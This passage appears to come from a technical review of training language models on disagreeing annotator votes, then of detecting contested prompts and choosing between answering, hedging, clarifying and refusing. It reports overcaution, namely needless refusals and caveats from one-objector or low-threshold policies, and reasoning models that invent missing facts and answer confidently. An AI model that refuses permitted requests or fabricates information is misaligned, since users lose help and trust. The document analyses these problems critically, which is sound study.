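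The new method helped most where the baseline had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, a method called SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, or to 26.1% with the new method. DPO on the same data lowered Qwen's length-controlled win rate from 49.1% to 44.3%, or to 46.4% with the new method. Both models scored higher before training than after it, even with the new method.

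Their ablation, with Llama trained by DPO on MultiPref, separates the two parts of the method:

| Training | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Weights only | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Estimated labels only | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Both | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Weighting alone does not help. Adding it to the estimated labels gains 0.8 points on one measure and 1.2 on the other. Both gains are smaller than the standard error, which is about 2 points for a win rate near 45% on 500 prompts, and the training settings list only one random seed.

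Stronger weights did no better. When Huang and colleagues used the consistency s itself as the weight, which gives a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.03, the length-controlled rate was 35.54%, the same as for plain DPO and lower than with estimated labels alone. Part of the loss may come from smaller updates overall, since most weights shrink. When they varied λ, the best length-controlled result, 39.08%, came at λ = 3, which is close to having no weights because a 5–0 vote gets 0.66 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.50.

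Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first two steps, which mainly remove data. The share of comparisons dropped as ties rises from 12.3% to 29.0% on MultiPref and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues report that training takes 19% less time per epoch on MultiPref. They credit this partly to the weighting, but the training set is also 19% smaller.

A useful control would drop the same number of comparisons, choosing them by vote count alone, with no reliability scores. The paper's closest comparison is a filter that removes votes whose annotators said they were unsure or guessing. This filter raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, about as much as the estimated labels did, although it affected only 4% of votes.

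The reliability scores for HelpSteer2 have a further problem because, as Jha notes, the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated each position in the list of votes as one annotator, as if one person had cast every first vote and another every second vote. They point out that the six positions show different scoring patterns, with larger score gaps between responses in the fourth and fifth, and take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in annotation. But HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth annotator mainly when the first three disagreed, so those positions would look different even if each vote came from a random person.

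### Training on the vote share

Soft labels need no estimate of who is reliable. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, set the target to

(v_A + c) / (v_A + v_B + 2c)

where v_A and v_B are the vote counts and c is the number of imaginary votes for each side. With c at 1, a 3–2 vote gives a target of 0.57 and a 300–200 vote gives 0.60.

They trained on Reddit comments with their vote counts and compared each result with the model before preference training. These are the length-controlled win rates for LLaMA 7B:

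| Training | Reddit prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.0% | 24.2% |
| Same soft label, 0.7, for every comparison | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Soft labels from the votes | 41.4% | 49.6% |

DPO made this model much worse, probably because margins kept growing. Conservative DPO, in the second row, ignores the votes but gives every margin a point at which to stop growing, and it accounts for most of the recovery. Using the votes adds another 3 to 4 points. With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, vote-based labels beat DPO by less than one point, and conservative DPO did worse than DPO. Reddit votes are also a loose substitute for a panel's votes, since nobody asked the voters to choose between two comments.

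*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that matching the vote share is the wrong goal for a model that writes text. If people like two responses equally, a soft label of 0.5 pushes the model to even out their rewards, which uses up training on a choice that doesn't matter. The paper instead multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1. The push becomes

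(2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)m))

which is zero for an even split. For a 60–40 split it is 0.10 at a margin of 0 and still 0.07 at a margin of 3, so this is a form of weighting, with no stopping point.

The paper illustrates the problem with a toy task that has 100 possible actions. The training examples cluster around two of them, and one cluster has low rewards. Soft labels recovered the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favored the low-reward cluster because it was common in the data. Ordinary DPO exaggerated the rewards enough to overcome this. A team could get much the same effect by keeping accurate rewards and lowering β, the constant that holds the model near its reference. In the paper's language-model experiments, the geometric version did better than conservative DPO, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. However, the soft labels in those experiments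 came from an AI judge.

Whether soft labels make a chatbot's answers as varied as people's preferences also depends on the constant β. In DPO, the reward margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the two responses. With β at 0.1, the 0.405 margin from a 60–40 soft label multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes A 98% of the time when it writes one of the two. Its outputs would match the 60–40 split in the rewards only if β were 1.

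Evidence that soft labels teach a model how people's votes split comes from classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets of text and images. Models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate on each dataset. The KL divergence between predicted and actual vote distributions was 32% lower on average, and the entropy of predictions correlated 61% more strongly with the entropy of votes.

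A team can also train on the votes one at a time. Three votes for A and two for B together push the margin by 3(1 − σ(m)) − 2σ(m), which is five times the soft-label push. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that drawing one random vote per item in each pass has the same expected loss as the soft label. On photographs from CIFAR-10H, single votes did better than soft labels when each item had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available. Preference datasets have few votes per comparison, so training on single votes is worth testing there.

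### Weights from the model's own fit

When each comparison has only one label, the votes can't show which labels to doubt. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, look for doubtful labels by checking which ones the trained model contradicts. If m is now the margin in favor of the labeled winner, they give the label a probability of

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

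When w is 1, the formula is ordinary DPO. When w is 0.5, the label has no effect, and when w is 0, training reverses the label, so w works differently from a loss multiplier.

The method starts with an ordinary DPO run and divides every margin by a measure of the margins' spread. Labels that match the model's ranking, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of 1. The team lowers the weights of the rest, retrains, and repeats the cycle. In the language-model experiment, the cutoff was a margin 0.85 spreads against the label. At that cutoff, a label with a margin 2 spreads against it gets a weight of about 0.66 on the first update.

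This procedure does not measure whether people disagreed. If the model has learned that longer answers usually win, a 3–2 vote for the longer answer keeps its full weight and continues to push the margin up, while the procedure could down-weight even a 5–0 vote for the shorter one. The method handles random mistakes well, but it will also treat the votes of a consistent minority as errors.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy of any such method. Even if the true margin m is known, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible guess from one label about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|). This is 5% at a margin of 3, but 40% at a margin of 0.405. So no algorithm can reliably distinguish a mistake from a minority preference using a single label on a contested comparison.

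In their main language-model test, they reversed a random share of about 20,000 labels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, with a reward model as judge:

| Training | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| DPO corrected for the known error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
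| *PLC-DPO* | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO may do badly here because it counts the noise twice. If 30% of the labels on clear-cut comparisons are reversed, the model already learns from them that the better response wins 70% of the time. Softening each label to 0.7 lowers that to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A soft label taken from real votes avoids this because it counts the disagreement only once.

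The two best methods outperform DPO on clean labels, but probably not by finding reversed labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each comparison as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied, with proportions that depend on the margin. Luo and colleagues found that its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Their own method caught only about 30% of the reversals, and at least half of its flags were false alarms. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed. They seem more likely to help by limiting how far the margins grow, as conservative DPO did for LLaMA 7B.

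In simulations with a simple linear model, the method was much better at finding errors, and 91% of its flags were correct when only clear-cut labels had been reversed. It worked poorly when reversals depended on a feature of the responses, as they would if a group of annotators always preferred brevity. The average error in the direction of the learned preferences was then 0.57 radians, against 0.59 for DPO and 0.38 when reversals were random.

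### The objection from minority preferences

The main objection to these methods is that they remove minority views from training. On any single comparison, a lower weight favors the minority, because it weakens the push towards the response the majority chose. Across the dataset, however, the remaining comparisons exaggerate the majority's preference, as the table of predictions showed, and reliability scores reduce the influence of people who often dissent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes an argument from earlier work on offensive language that the majority may be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority of the annotators. A reliability model would then give its lowest scores to the annotators best placed to judge the statement.

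Chua and colleagues offer evidence that picking a single winner discards responses many people accept. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that discussed language and national identity. Chua and colleagues argue that when training discards such answers, the model may learn to treat less common viewpoints as lower in quality.

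The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Their written reasons show that they weren't choosing at random, but the count alone doesn't show that the answers appealed to different groups. The study also didn't train a model. Its most useful lesson for training is that asking annotators to pick one of two acceptable answers loses information, because neither a weight nor a soft label records that the rejected answer was also acceptable.

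In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on preferences from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. Whenever an annotator's choice contradicted the general model, they multiplied the loss by e^m, where m is the general model's margin for the chosen response. This weighting can remove most of a comparison's loss, since a margin of −1 gives a weight of 0.37 and a margin of −3 gives 0.05.

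| Training | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on pairs where people contradict the general model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Contradicting pairs only, equal weight | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicting pairs only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |

With weighting alone, accuracy on the contradicting pairs fell in every country, and the models still agreed with the general model on 82% of them. Overall accuracy didn't improve to make up for it.

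Oh and colleagues argue that the weighting helps keep a country's model balanced, because a choice that strongly contradicts the general model is more likely to be an error or an outlier, and high accuracy on these pairs can be a sign of skew. The third row supports this, since training only on contradicting pairs made the models worse than chance overall. Their best combination, in the last row, keeps only the pairs that contradict the general model and gives less weight to the strongest contradictions. But each label reflects one person's scores, so we can't tell from the data whether an unusual choice was a mistake, a personal taste or a view that most of the country shares. Several votes per pair would help tell these apart.

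Another reply is to base the weights on something other than agreement. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights annotators by how likely they are to be selected for a representative panel, like a citizens' assembly. It first averages each person's loss over all their comparisons, so someone who labeled 1,000 doesn't outweigh someone who labeled 50. This corrects for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, but it doesn't help a minority already represented in proportion, because the model still learns a single reward for everyone.

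*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects reliability weighting to epistemic voting, which assumes that there is a true answer. Where preferences are subjective and disagreement can be legitimate, the paper suggests voting rules that return several winners or a distribution, though these often need more information from annotators than a single choice.

However, a model needs some way to act on a distribution of preferences. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on synthetic conversations whose opinions followed national survey results. Under DPO, the reward margins for the most common opinions rose, while those for the rarest stayed negative and kept falling. Some negative margins are unavoidable when each response has a single reward. But if opinion split 60–40, the margin for the minority's preference would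 settle at −0.405 in a model that matched the split, rather than continuing to fall.

In their alternative, the model first produces a token that stands for an opinion, and training matches the probabilities of these tokens to the survey. The model then writes a response that expresses the chosen opinion. DPO compares responses only given that opinion, so people who disagree no longer pull the same reward in opposite directions. This brought the mix of opinions closer to the survey, whereas DPO alone moved it further away. The method suits a model that simulates a population, but for the necklace question it would give a random 40% of users a short answer, whether or not they like short answers.

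### When each treatment is defensible

Dropping a comparison is reasonable when the responses are nearly identical or the prompt is broken. Before deleting every comparison with a 3–2 vote, a team should read a sample of them and check which topics would disappear from the training data.

Weighting the majority label makes sense when there is a correct answer and people sometimes miss it, as with factual claims or code. Even then, there is little evidence that weighting itself helps, and Huang and colleagues' ablation suggests that better labels matter more. A team that uses reliability scores should put little trust in scores based on only a few votes.

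For style, length and contested values, the vote share is the better target, whether the team uses it as a soft label or trains on the individual votes. It is also the simplest option, because nobody has to judge who is right. However, the vote share depends on who voted, and training on it fits one reward to everybody. If the team knows which users prefer what, giving the model that information is better than training it on the average.

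A noise model is easiest to defend when each comparison has one label and the team has measured how often annotators make mistakes, for example by asking the same people again. Without that measurement, the team has to guess the error rate, and the guess changes the estimated preference. A 60% vote implies a 60% preference if no votes are wrong, 67% if one in five is wrong, and 100% if two in five are.

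None of these studies compares all four treatments on the same votes. A fair test would train on equal numbers of comparisons and keep the average weight the same, since fewer examples or smaller updates can change the results by themselves. It would also check the reward model against held-out vote shares, separately for each group of annotators. Win rates from a single automatic judge can't show whether training preserved a minority's preferences.

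## Flagging contested prompts for hedging, clarification or refusal

Weights and soft labels change what a model learns from comparisons that annotators have already judged. A finished chatbot also has to answer new prompts, and on some of them it would do better to ask a clarifying question, set out several views or refuse than to give one confident answer. To find these prompts in advance, a team needs to score the prompt itself, whereas the detectors described earlier score responses and comparisons.

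### From response scores to a flag on the prompt

Zhang and colleagues measure a prompt's divisiveness by averaging the scores of responses to it from five language models. Their five-class reward model scores each response as the predicted share of 1s times the predicted share of 5s. They can then flag every prompt whose average is above a set threshold.

Suppose the model expects 30% of annotators to give one response a 1 and 30% to give it a 5. The product is 0.09, and the highest possible value is 0.25. Here are two prompts with made-up scores:

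| Prompt | Scores of the five responses | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to physically discipline a pet | 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.082 | 0.09 |
| Gold or silver necklace | 0.16, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.16 |

The necklace prompt has the most divisive single response, perhaps one with a joke that half of annotators hate. Its other four responses show that a model can easily answer it without dividing people, so it makes sense that the pet prompt ranks first.

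Averaging also removes some of the detector's noise. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.65 on single responses and its errors on the five responses are independent, the average would have an AUROC of about 0.81. But the five responses share a prompt and one reward model scores them all, so the errors probably overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the AUROC would only reach 0.69. (Both figures assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.)

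Whether a prompt looks contested also depends on which models' responses the team scores. If all five language models answer a vague prompt by asking what the user meant, annotators may be content with every response, and the prompt will look uncontested. The same prompt could look divisive if five other models each guessed at a meaning. The team should therefore score responses from the model it plans to release and from a few models that behave differently.

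### How many flags are right

Suppose 15% of prompts are contested and the detector has an AUROC of 0.65, about what the five-class model achieved on HelpSteer2 comparisons. If the team sets the threshold so that the detector flags 25% of the uncontested prompts, it also flags 45% of the contested ones under the bell-curve assumption.

Out of 1,000 prompts, 150 are contested. The detector flags 67 of these and about 212 of the 850 uncontested prompts, so about 24% of its flags are correct. That is better than the 15% expected from flagging at random, but most flags are still false alarms because uncontested prompts are so much more common.

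A different threshold changes which kind of mistake the team makes:

| Uncontested prompts flagged | Contested prompts flagged | Flags that are right | Prompts left unflagged | Contested share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 94% | 13.8% |
| 25% | 45% | 24% | 72% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 71% | 20% | 47% | 9.4% |

The last two columns are points on a risk-coverage curve, and changing the threshold gives the other points. Coverage is the share of prompts that the system answers normally, and risk is the share of those prompts that were contested, which count as errors here. A detector no better than chance would leave the risk at 15% at every level of coverage, while a perfect one would reduce it to 0 at 85% coverage. This detector reduces the risk from 15% to 9.4% at 50% coverage. Selective prediction, which Inoshita and Ueno tested on emotion labels, relies on the same trade-off.

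Even if averaging raised the AUROC to 0.81, only a third of the flags would be correct at the 25% setting. The share of correct flags also falls when contested prompts are rarer. If 5% of prompts are contested and the threshold doesn't change, about 9% of the original detector's flags are correct. A team that tunes its threshold on provocative prompts and then applies it to ordinary traffic will get far more false alarms than it expects.

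### When abstaining is worth the cost

Whether a 24% chance of being right justifies action depends on the action. Let c be the probability that a prompt is contested, given its score. Let a be the cost of a plain answer to a contested prompt, and b the cost of abstaining on an uncontested one. If the other two outcomes cost nothing, abstaining is cheaper on average when c × a is greater than (1 − c) × b, or

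c > b / (a + b)

The table applies this rule to the detector with an AUROC of 0.65:

| Cost of needless abstention, compared with a plain answer to a contested prompt | Abstain when c is above | Share of prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.05% |
| One third | 25% | 9% |
| One ninth | 10% | 74% |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the detector is almost useless, because it gives only about one prompt in 2,000 a probability above 50%. This is the main argument against automatic refusal. Refusing a harmless request seriously fails the user, and even a correctly flagged prompt may call for something other than refusal. An unnecessary short caveat does much less harm, so weaker evidence can justify adding one. But at the lowest penalty in the table, the rule adds the caveat to three-quarters of all prompts, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

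Human review differs because every flag incurs its cost, h. If review always leads to the right action, it is worthwhile when c is greater than h/a. If a review costs a fifth as much as a plain answer to a contested prompt, the threshold is 20%, and reviewers would read about 21% of prompts. At the 25% setting above, reviewing the 280 flagged prompts finds 67 contested ones, compared with 42 in a random sample of the same size. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect any user. A person can't read every message before a chatbot replies, so review suits training data, test sets and types of prompt common enough to justify a policy.

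All of these rules need the probability that a prompt is contested. To convert the divisiveness score into that probability, the team has to collect votes on prompts across the range of scores and measure what fraction are contested at each level.

### Matching the response to the reason for disagreement

A correct flag shows only that people disagree. The right response depends on why they do:

| Reason for the split | Response | Example |
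|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several readings | Ask, or answer each reading | A request for a dog's dose of medicine that leaves out its weight |
| People's values differ | Present the main views | Whether to remove "In God We Trust" from US currency |
| Only the style is in dispute | Follow the user's cues, or use a default | How long the necklace answer should be |
| One response contains an error | Check the fact and correct it | An algorithm that doesn't solve the stated problem |
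| The answer might cause harm | Apply a safety rule | Ways to physically discipline a pet |

When a prompt is unclear, annotators have to guess what the user wanted. The user already knows, so the chatbot can settle the disagreement by asking, though the user then has to send another message. Let r be the probability of the more likely reading, w the harm from answering the wrong one, and t the burden of being asked. Asking is better than guessing when (1 − r) × w is greater than t. For the prompt about pretending to be a PostgreSQL server, a wrong guess would add about one message, the same as a question, so the chatbot may as well guess. In the medicine example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a wrong guess about the dog's weight could poison the dog, so asking is worthwhile even if the chatbot is fairly sure. When each reading has a short answer, as with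 the two dates for Malaysian independence, giving all the answers may be better than guessing or asking.

Asking the user to clarify helps less when the disagreement is about values. If the chatbot asks for the user's political views and then argues for them, it pleases the user without informing them. Setting out the main positions is a better default. But a factual question is still factual when annotators split on it, and some disagreements still call for a definite answer. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, give the example of whether drinking alcohol is legal. Laws differ by country, and a developer in one country may want its model to state the local rule. They add that people can also disagree about whether a question is contested at all, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

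A chatbot doesn't need to hedge when annotators disagree about style. A user who asks what "Schrödinger's cat" means, and says they aren't sure they understand it, has already shown how technical the answer should be. Without such cues, the chatbot can use a default length and change it on request.

Refusal is the hardest of the three to justify from annotator votes alone. In one MultiPref prompt that divided annotators, the user asked what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other went along with the idea. The disagreement shows that some people find the request troubling, but not that an answer would help anyone do harm. A safety rule has to address that directly, based on what the answer would let a person do that they couldn't do before.

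The divisiveness score doesn't separate these causes, so the team needs a second step in which a person or another model assigns one. Mistakes at that step matter as much as mistakes in the flag, and even the researchers who drew up the list found it difficult to classify causes.

### Refusing whenever one annotator objects

Some developers want a chatbot to refuse if anyone thinks it should, a policy that came up earlier with the pet prompt. If a proportion q of the population objects to answering and the team asks n annotators, the probability that at least one objects is

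1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share who object | 1 annotator | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 99.6% | about 100% |

If a single objection is enough to trigger a refusal, the refusal rate rises with the size of the panel, even when the prompts and people's opinions stay the same. A team that hires more annotators to measure opinion more precisely will also make its chatbot refuse more often. If the panel included every user, the policy would forbid almost everything. Larger panels also block more prompts by mistake. If nobody objects to a prompt but each annotator has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button, a panel of five will block 5% of such prompts and a panel of 100 will block 63%.

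The case for the policy is that a lone objector sometimes knows something the others don't. A chemist might recognize a dangerous request that looks harmless to everybody else, and a majority vote would overrule the chemist. But random panels also give poor protection against such dangers. If one annotator in 20 has the relevant knowledge, a panel of five will include such a person only 23% of the time. Sending these prompts to specialists is more reliable.

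Requiring two objections from a panel of five, instead of one, cuts refusals caused by wrong clicks from 5% to 0.1%, but it also cuts the refusal rate for prompts that 20% of people object to from 67% to 26%. It is better to set the limit as a share of a named population, such as "refuse if more than 10% would object", and to estimate that share with an appropriate margin of error. This keeps the standard the same when the panel grows. One objection can still prompt somebody to read the annotator's reason, and if the reason is good, the team can write a rule for all similar prompts.

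### How developers write these choices into policy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes a chain of command that sets priorities among conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nothing in a conversation can override root-level rules. Such an order is useful for contested prompts because it determines who can settle a disagreement. For example, users should be able to change a default response length, so it belongs at a level they can override, while a safety rule that must always hold belongs at the top.

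The same release notes record that OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal style with "safe completion" in September 2025, expecting the change to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. In August 2026, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was also meant to reduce hedging by cutting unnecessary caveats and dead ends. A threshold that adds a caveat to three-quarters of prompts would work against that aim.

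Anthropic uses *Claude's constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on how its model Claude should behave, though the company acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also built an automated test of political even-handedness, with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own model, but it published the code so others can repeat it. A useful check would be to ask people with opposing politics whether they find the same responses fair.

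People's disagreements can inform these policies without deciding individual prompts. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behavior in areas where values matter, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It clarified or updated the document in response to some of the differences, but didn't adopt others because they raised practical difficulties. This seems a better use of divided opinion than automatic flags, because people consider the reasons before any behavior changes. However, participants had to read English and about a third lived in the United States, so the exercise is weak evidence about opinion elsewhere.

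### What a divisiveness score found in WildBench

Zhang and colleagues tried their prompt score on WildBench, a benchmark that takes prompts from real conversations with chatbots and has a language model judge the responses. They scored responses from the benchmark's five highest-ranked models, sorted the prompts by average divisiveness and read the top 5% (50 prompts). In 21 of these (42%), some responses complied and others refused. Another 8 (16%) were underspecified.

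The score does find prompts that need attention, but the audit can't show how well it finds them. Zhang and colleagues read only the top 5% of the ranking, so we don't know whether prompts in the other 95% need attention less often, or how many contested prompts the score missed.

Disputes over whether to comply or refuse made up only 4% of the classified diverging comparisons in HelpSteer2, the dataset that trained the detector, but 42% of the top WildBench prompts. The two sets of prompts differ, but the formula probably explains part of the gap. A refusal can easily get a 1 from one person and a 5 from another, while a disagreement over length is more likely to produce the milder split that the formula misses. A team that uses this formula will mostly find disagreements about refusal, even though disagreements about length and format are more common.

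### Automated judges that penalize refusing and asking

In the same audit, WildBench's automated judge preferred the response that complied in every dispute over whether to comply or refuse. Six of the underspecified prompts had a response that asked for clarification, and that response lost five times. With only six cases, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

A larger analysis of MultiPref points the same way. Zhang and colleagues took comparisons that had divided annotators, on prompts from Anthropic's dataset about harmful requests, and asked a language model to pick a winner or declare a tie. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both refused, its choice depended on how:

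| Feature found in only one of two refusals | Refusal with it wins | Refusal without it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Prescribes a solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
| States plainly that it can't comply | 22% | 71% |

Some of these preferences are easy to defend, since a refusal that offers help is more useful than a bare one, but the preference for criticizing the user is harder to justify. Because a 3–1 vote counts as divided, the judge may sometimes have agreed with most annotators. The larger problem is that a developer who tests a consistent refusal policy with this judge will get a lower score even if the policy is sound.

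On unclear prompts from the CoCoNot dataset, the judge also scored responses that covered several readings higher on average (8.48 out of 10) than responses that asked for clarification (6.94). Scoring only the first response puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the score reflects the lack of an answer but not the better answer that would follow the user's reply. A fair test would have somebody reply to the question and then score the whole conversation.

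Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a benchmark from penalizing models for asking for clarification or refusing, but the benchmark would no longer measure how well models handle contested prompts. The removed prompts could form a separate test, in which the developer's policy defines the right behavior for each prompt.

### Neutral answers and partisan judges

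Radharapu and colleagues tested whether language models stay neutral on about 900 questions without a consensus answer. The questions, each with two defensible answers, come from ten datasets and cover moral dilemmas, social norms, politics, personal taste, unsolved scientific problems, and ambiguous causes or language. Where vote counts were available, the researchers mostly chose questions on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer.

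They gave five language models three roles. As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read an argument for each side, written by another copy of itself, and either compared the two or scored each from 0 to 10. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. A tie or equal scores counted as neutral. Averaging the ten datasets equally gives these rates of neutrality:

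| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each argument | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

Every model was far less neutral when it compared two arguments than when it answered directly. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that neutrality in a model's answers may be only a facade. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because answering and judging are different tasks. A judge that treats both positions as reasonable can still rate one essay as better argued, and the researchers found that the judges took reasoning and presentation into account. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers with no argument, it was extremely neutral. Equal scores are also only a rough sign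 of neutrality, since the judge gave most arguments high marks and the two scores were usually only about a point apart.

Another reason the answers were neutral is that the instructions let the models choose "debatable" from a list. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the questions without that option, it often picked a side.

The results still matter to a team that uses a language model in place of annotators. On questions that divide people, a Llama judge comparing two responses will almost never report a tie, so its labels will look like clear preferences and a reward model's training data will show no sign of the disagreement. On the datasets with human votes, judges that scored arguments separately gave verdicts closer to the distribution of people's answers than judges that compared them did. Changing the debating models made little difference to how often a judge called a tie, so stronger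 debaters are unlikely to solve the problem.

### Whether models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of questions that lack a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 such questions, along with ordinary questions that a model should answer. Besides subjective and underspecified questions, the benchmark includes questions that have unknown answers, rest on false premises or depend on facts that may have changed since training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information needed to solve them.

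They tested 20 models. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model did abstain. Here are some of the averages:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, the same model trained to reason | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the same model trained to reason | 81% | 46% |
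| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1, an OpenAI reasoning model | 80% | 66% |

Recall varied little with model size. It was 66%, 64% and 68% for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason lowered recall substantially, as the two pairs in the table show. The average drop, which Kirichenko and colleagues give as 24%, was 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original recall. The reasoning models often wrote down their doubts while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer, and some invented the missing information.

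It is less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. The researchers added the words "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning, which may have made it more likely to commit to an answer. OpenAI's o1 also reasons before it answers, and its recall was close to GPT-4o's.

Preference training seems to have helped. In the Tülu 3 models, which were released at several stages of training, DPO on preference comparisons raised average recall from 43% to 53% in the smaller model and from 57% to 67% in the larger one. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered it by one or two points. On questions with missing context, however, the full sequence of training made the smaller model worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few of these questions. It seems plausible that models learn to ask for missing information only if their training includes comparisons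 in which the response that asks for it is preferred.

Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) also helped. The prompt told models to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. This raised recall without many more unnecessary abstentions. Any method that uses annotator votes to decide when to hedge should have to beat this prompt, because it needs no votes.

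There are two reasons to treat the scores with caution. First, a small language model classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, but its instructions included the label stating whether the tested model should have abstained, which could make unclear responses look more correct than they were. Second, none of the tested models is newer than early 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so newer models may do better or worse than these scores.

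The benchmark has a more basic limitation for contested prompts because it counts a caveat, a clarifying question, a list of views and "I don't know" all as abstention. A chatbot could get full marks for answering "I don't know" to the question about the dog's medicine, when it should ask how much the dog weighs. The labels also come from the type of question, not from annotators voting on competing responses, so high recall would not show that a model hedges where people disagree.

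### The step from detection to better behavior

None of these studies tests whether flagging contested prompts makes a chatbot behave better. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to audit a benchmark and left its use in training to future work. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* and *AbstentionBench* measured how existing models behave, and neither used annotator variance to decide when a model should hedge, ask for clarification or refuse. The closest experiment described earlier is Lu and colleagues' training on vote shares, but their models classified texts and didn't have to choose how to answer a user.

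A direct test would randomly assign each flagged prompt to a plain answer or to the response that matches the cause of the disagreement. A third group of randomly chosen prompts would also get the matched response, to show whether the flags contribute anything. The people who wrote the prompts would then judge whether the whole conversation, including anything after a clarifying question, gave them what they needed. For contested values, people on each side of the issue would also need to judge whether the answer represents their view fairly. For safety, specialists would need to judge whether a refusal prevented any harm, since user satisfaction doesn't measure that.
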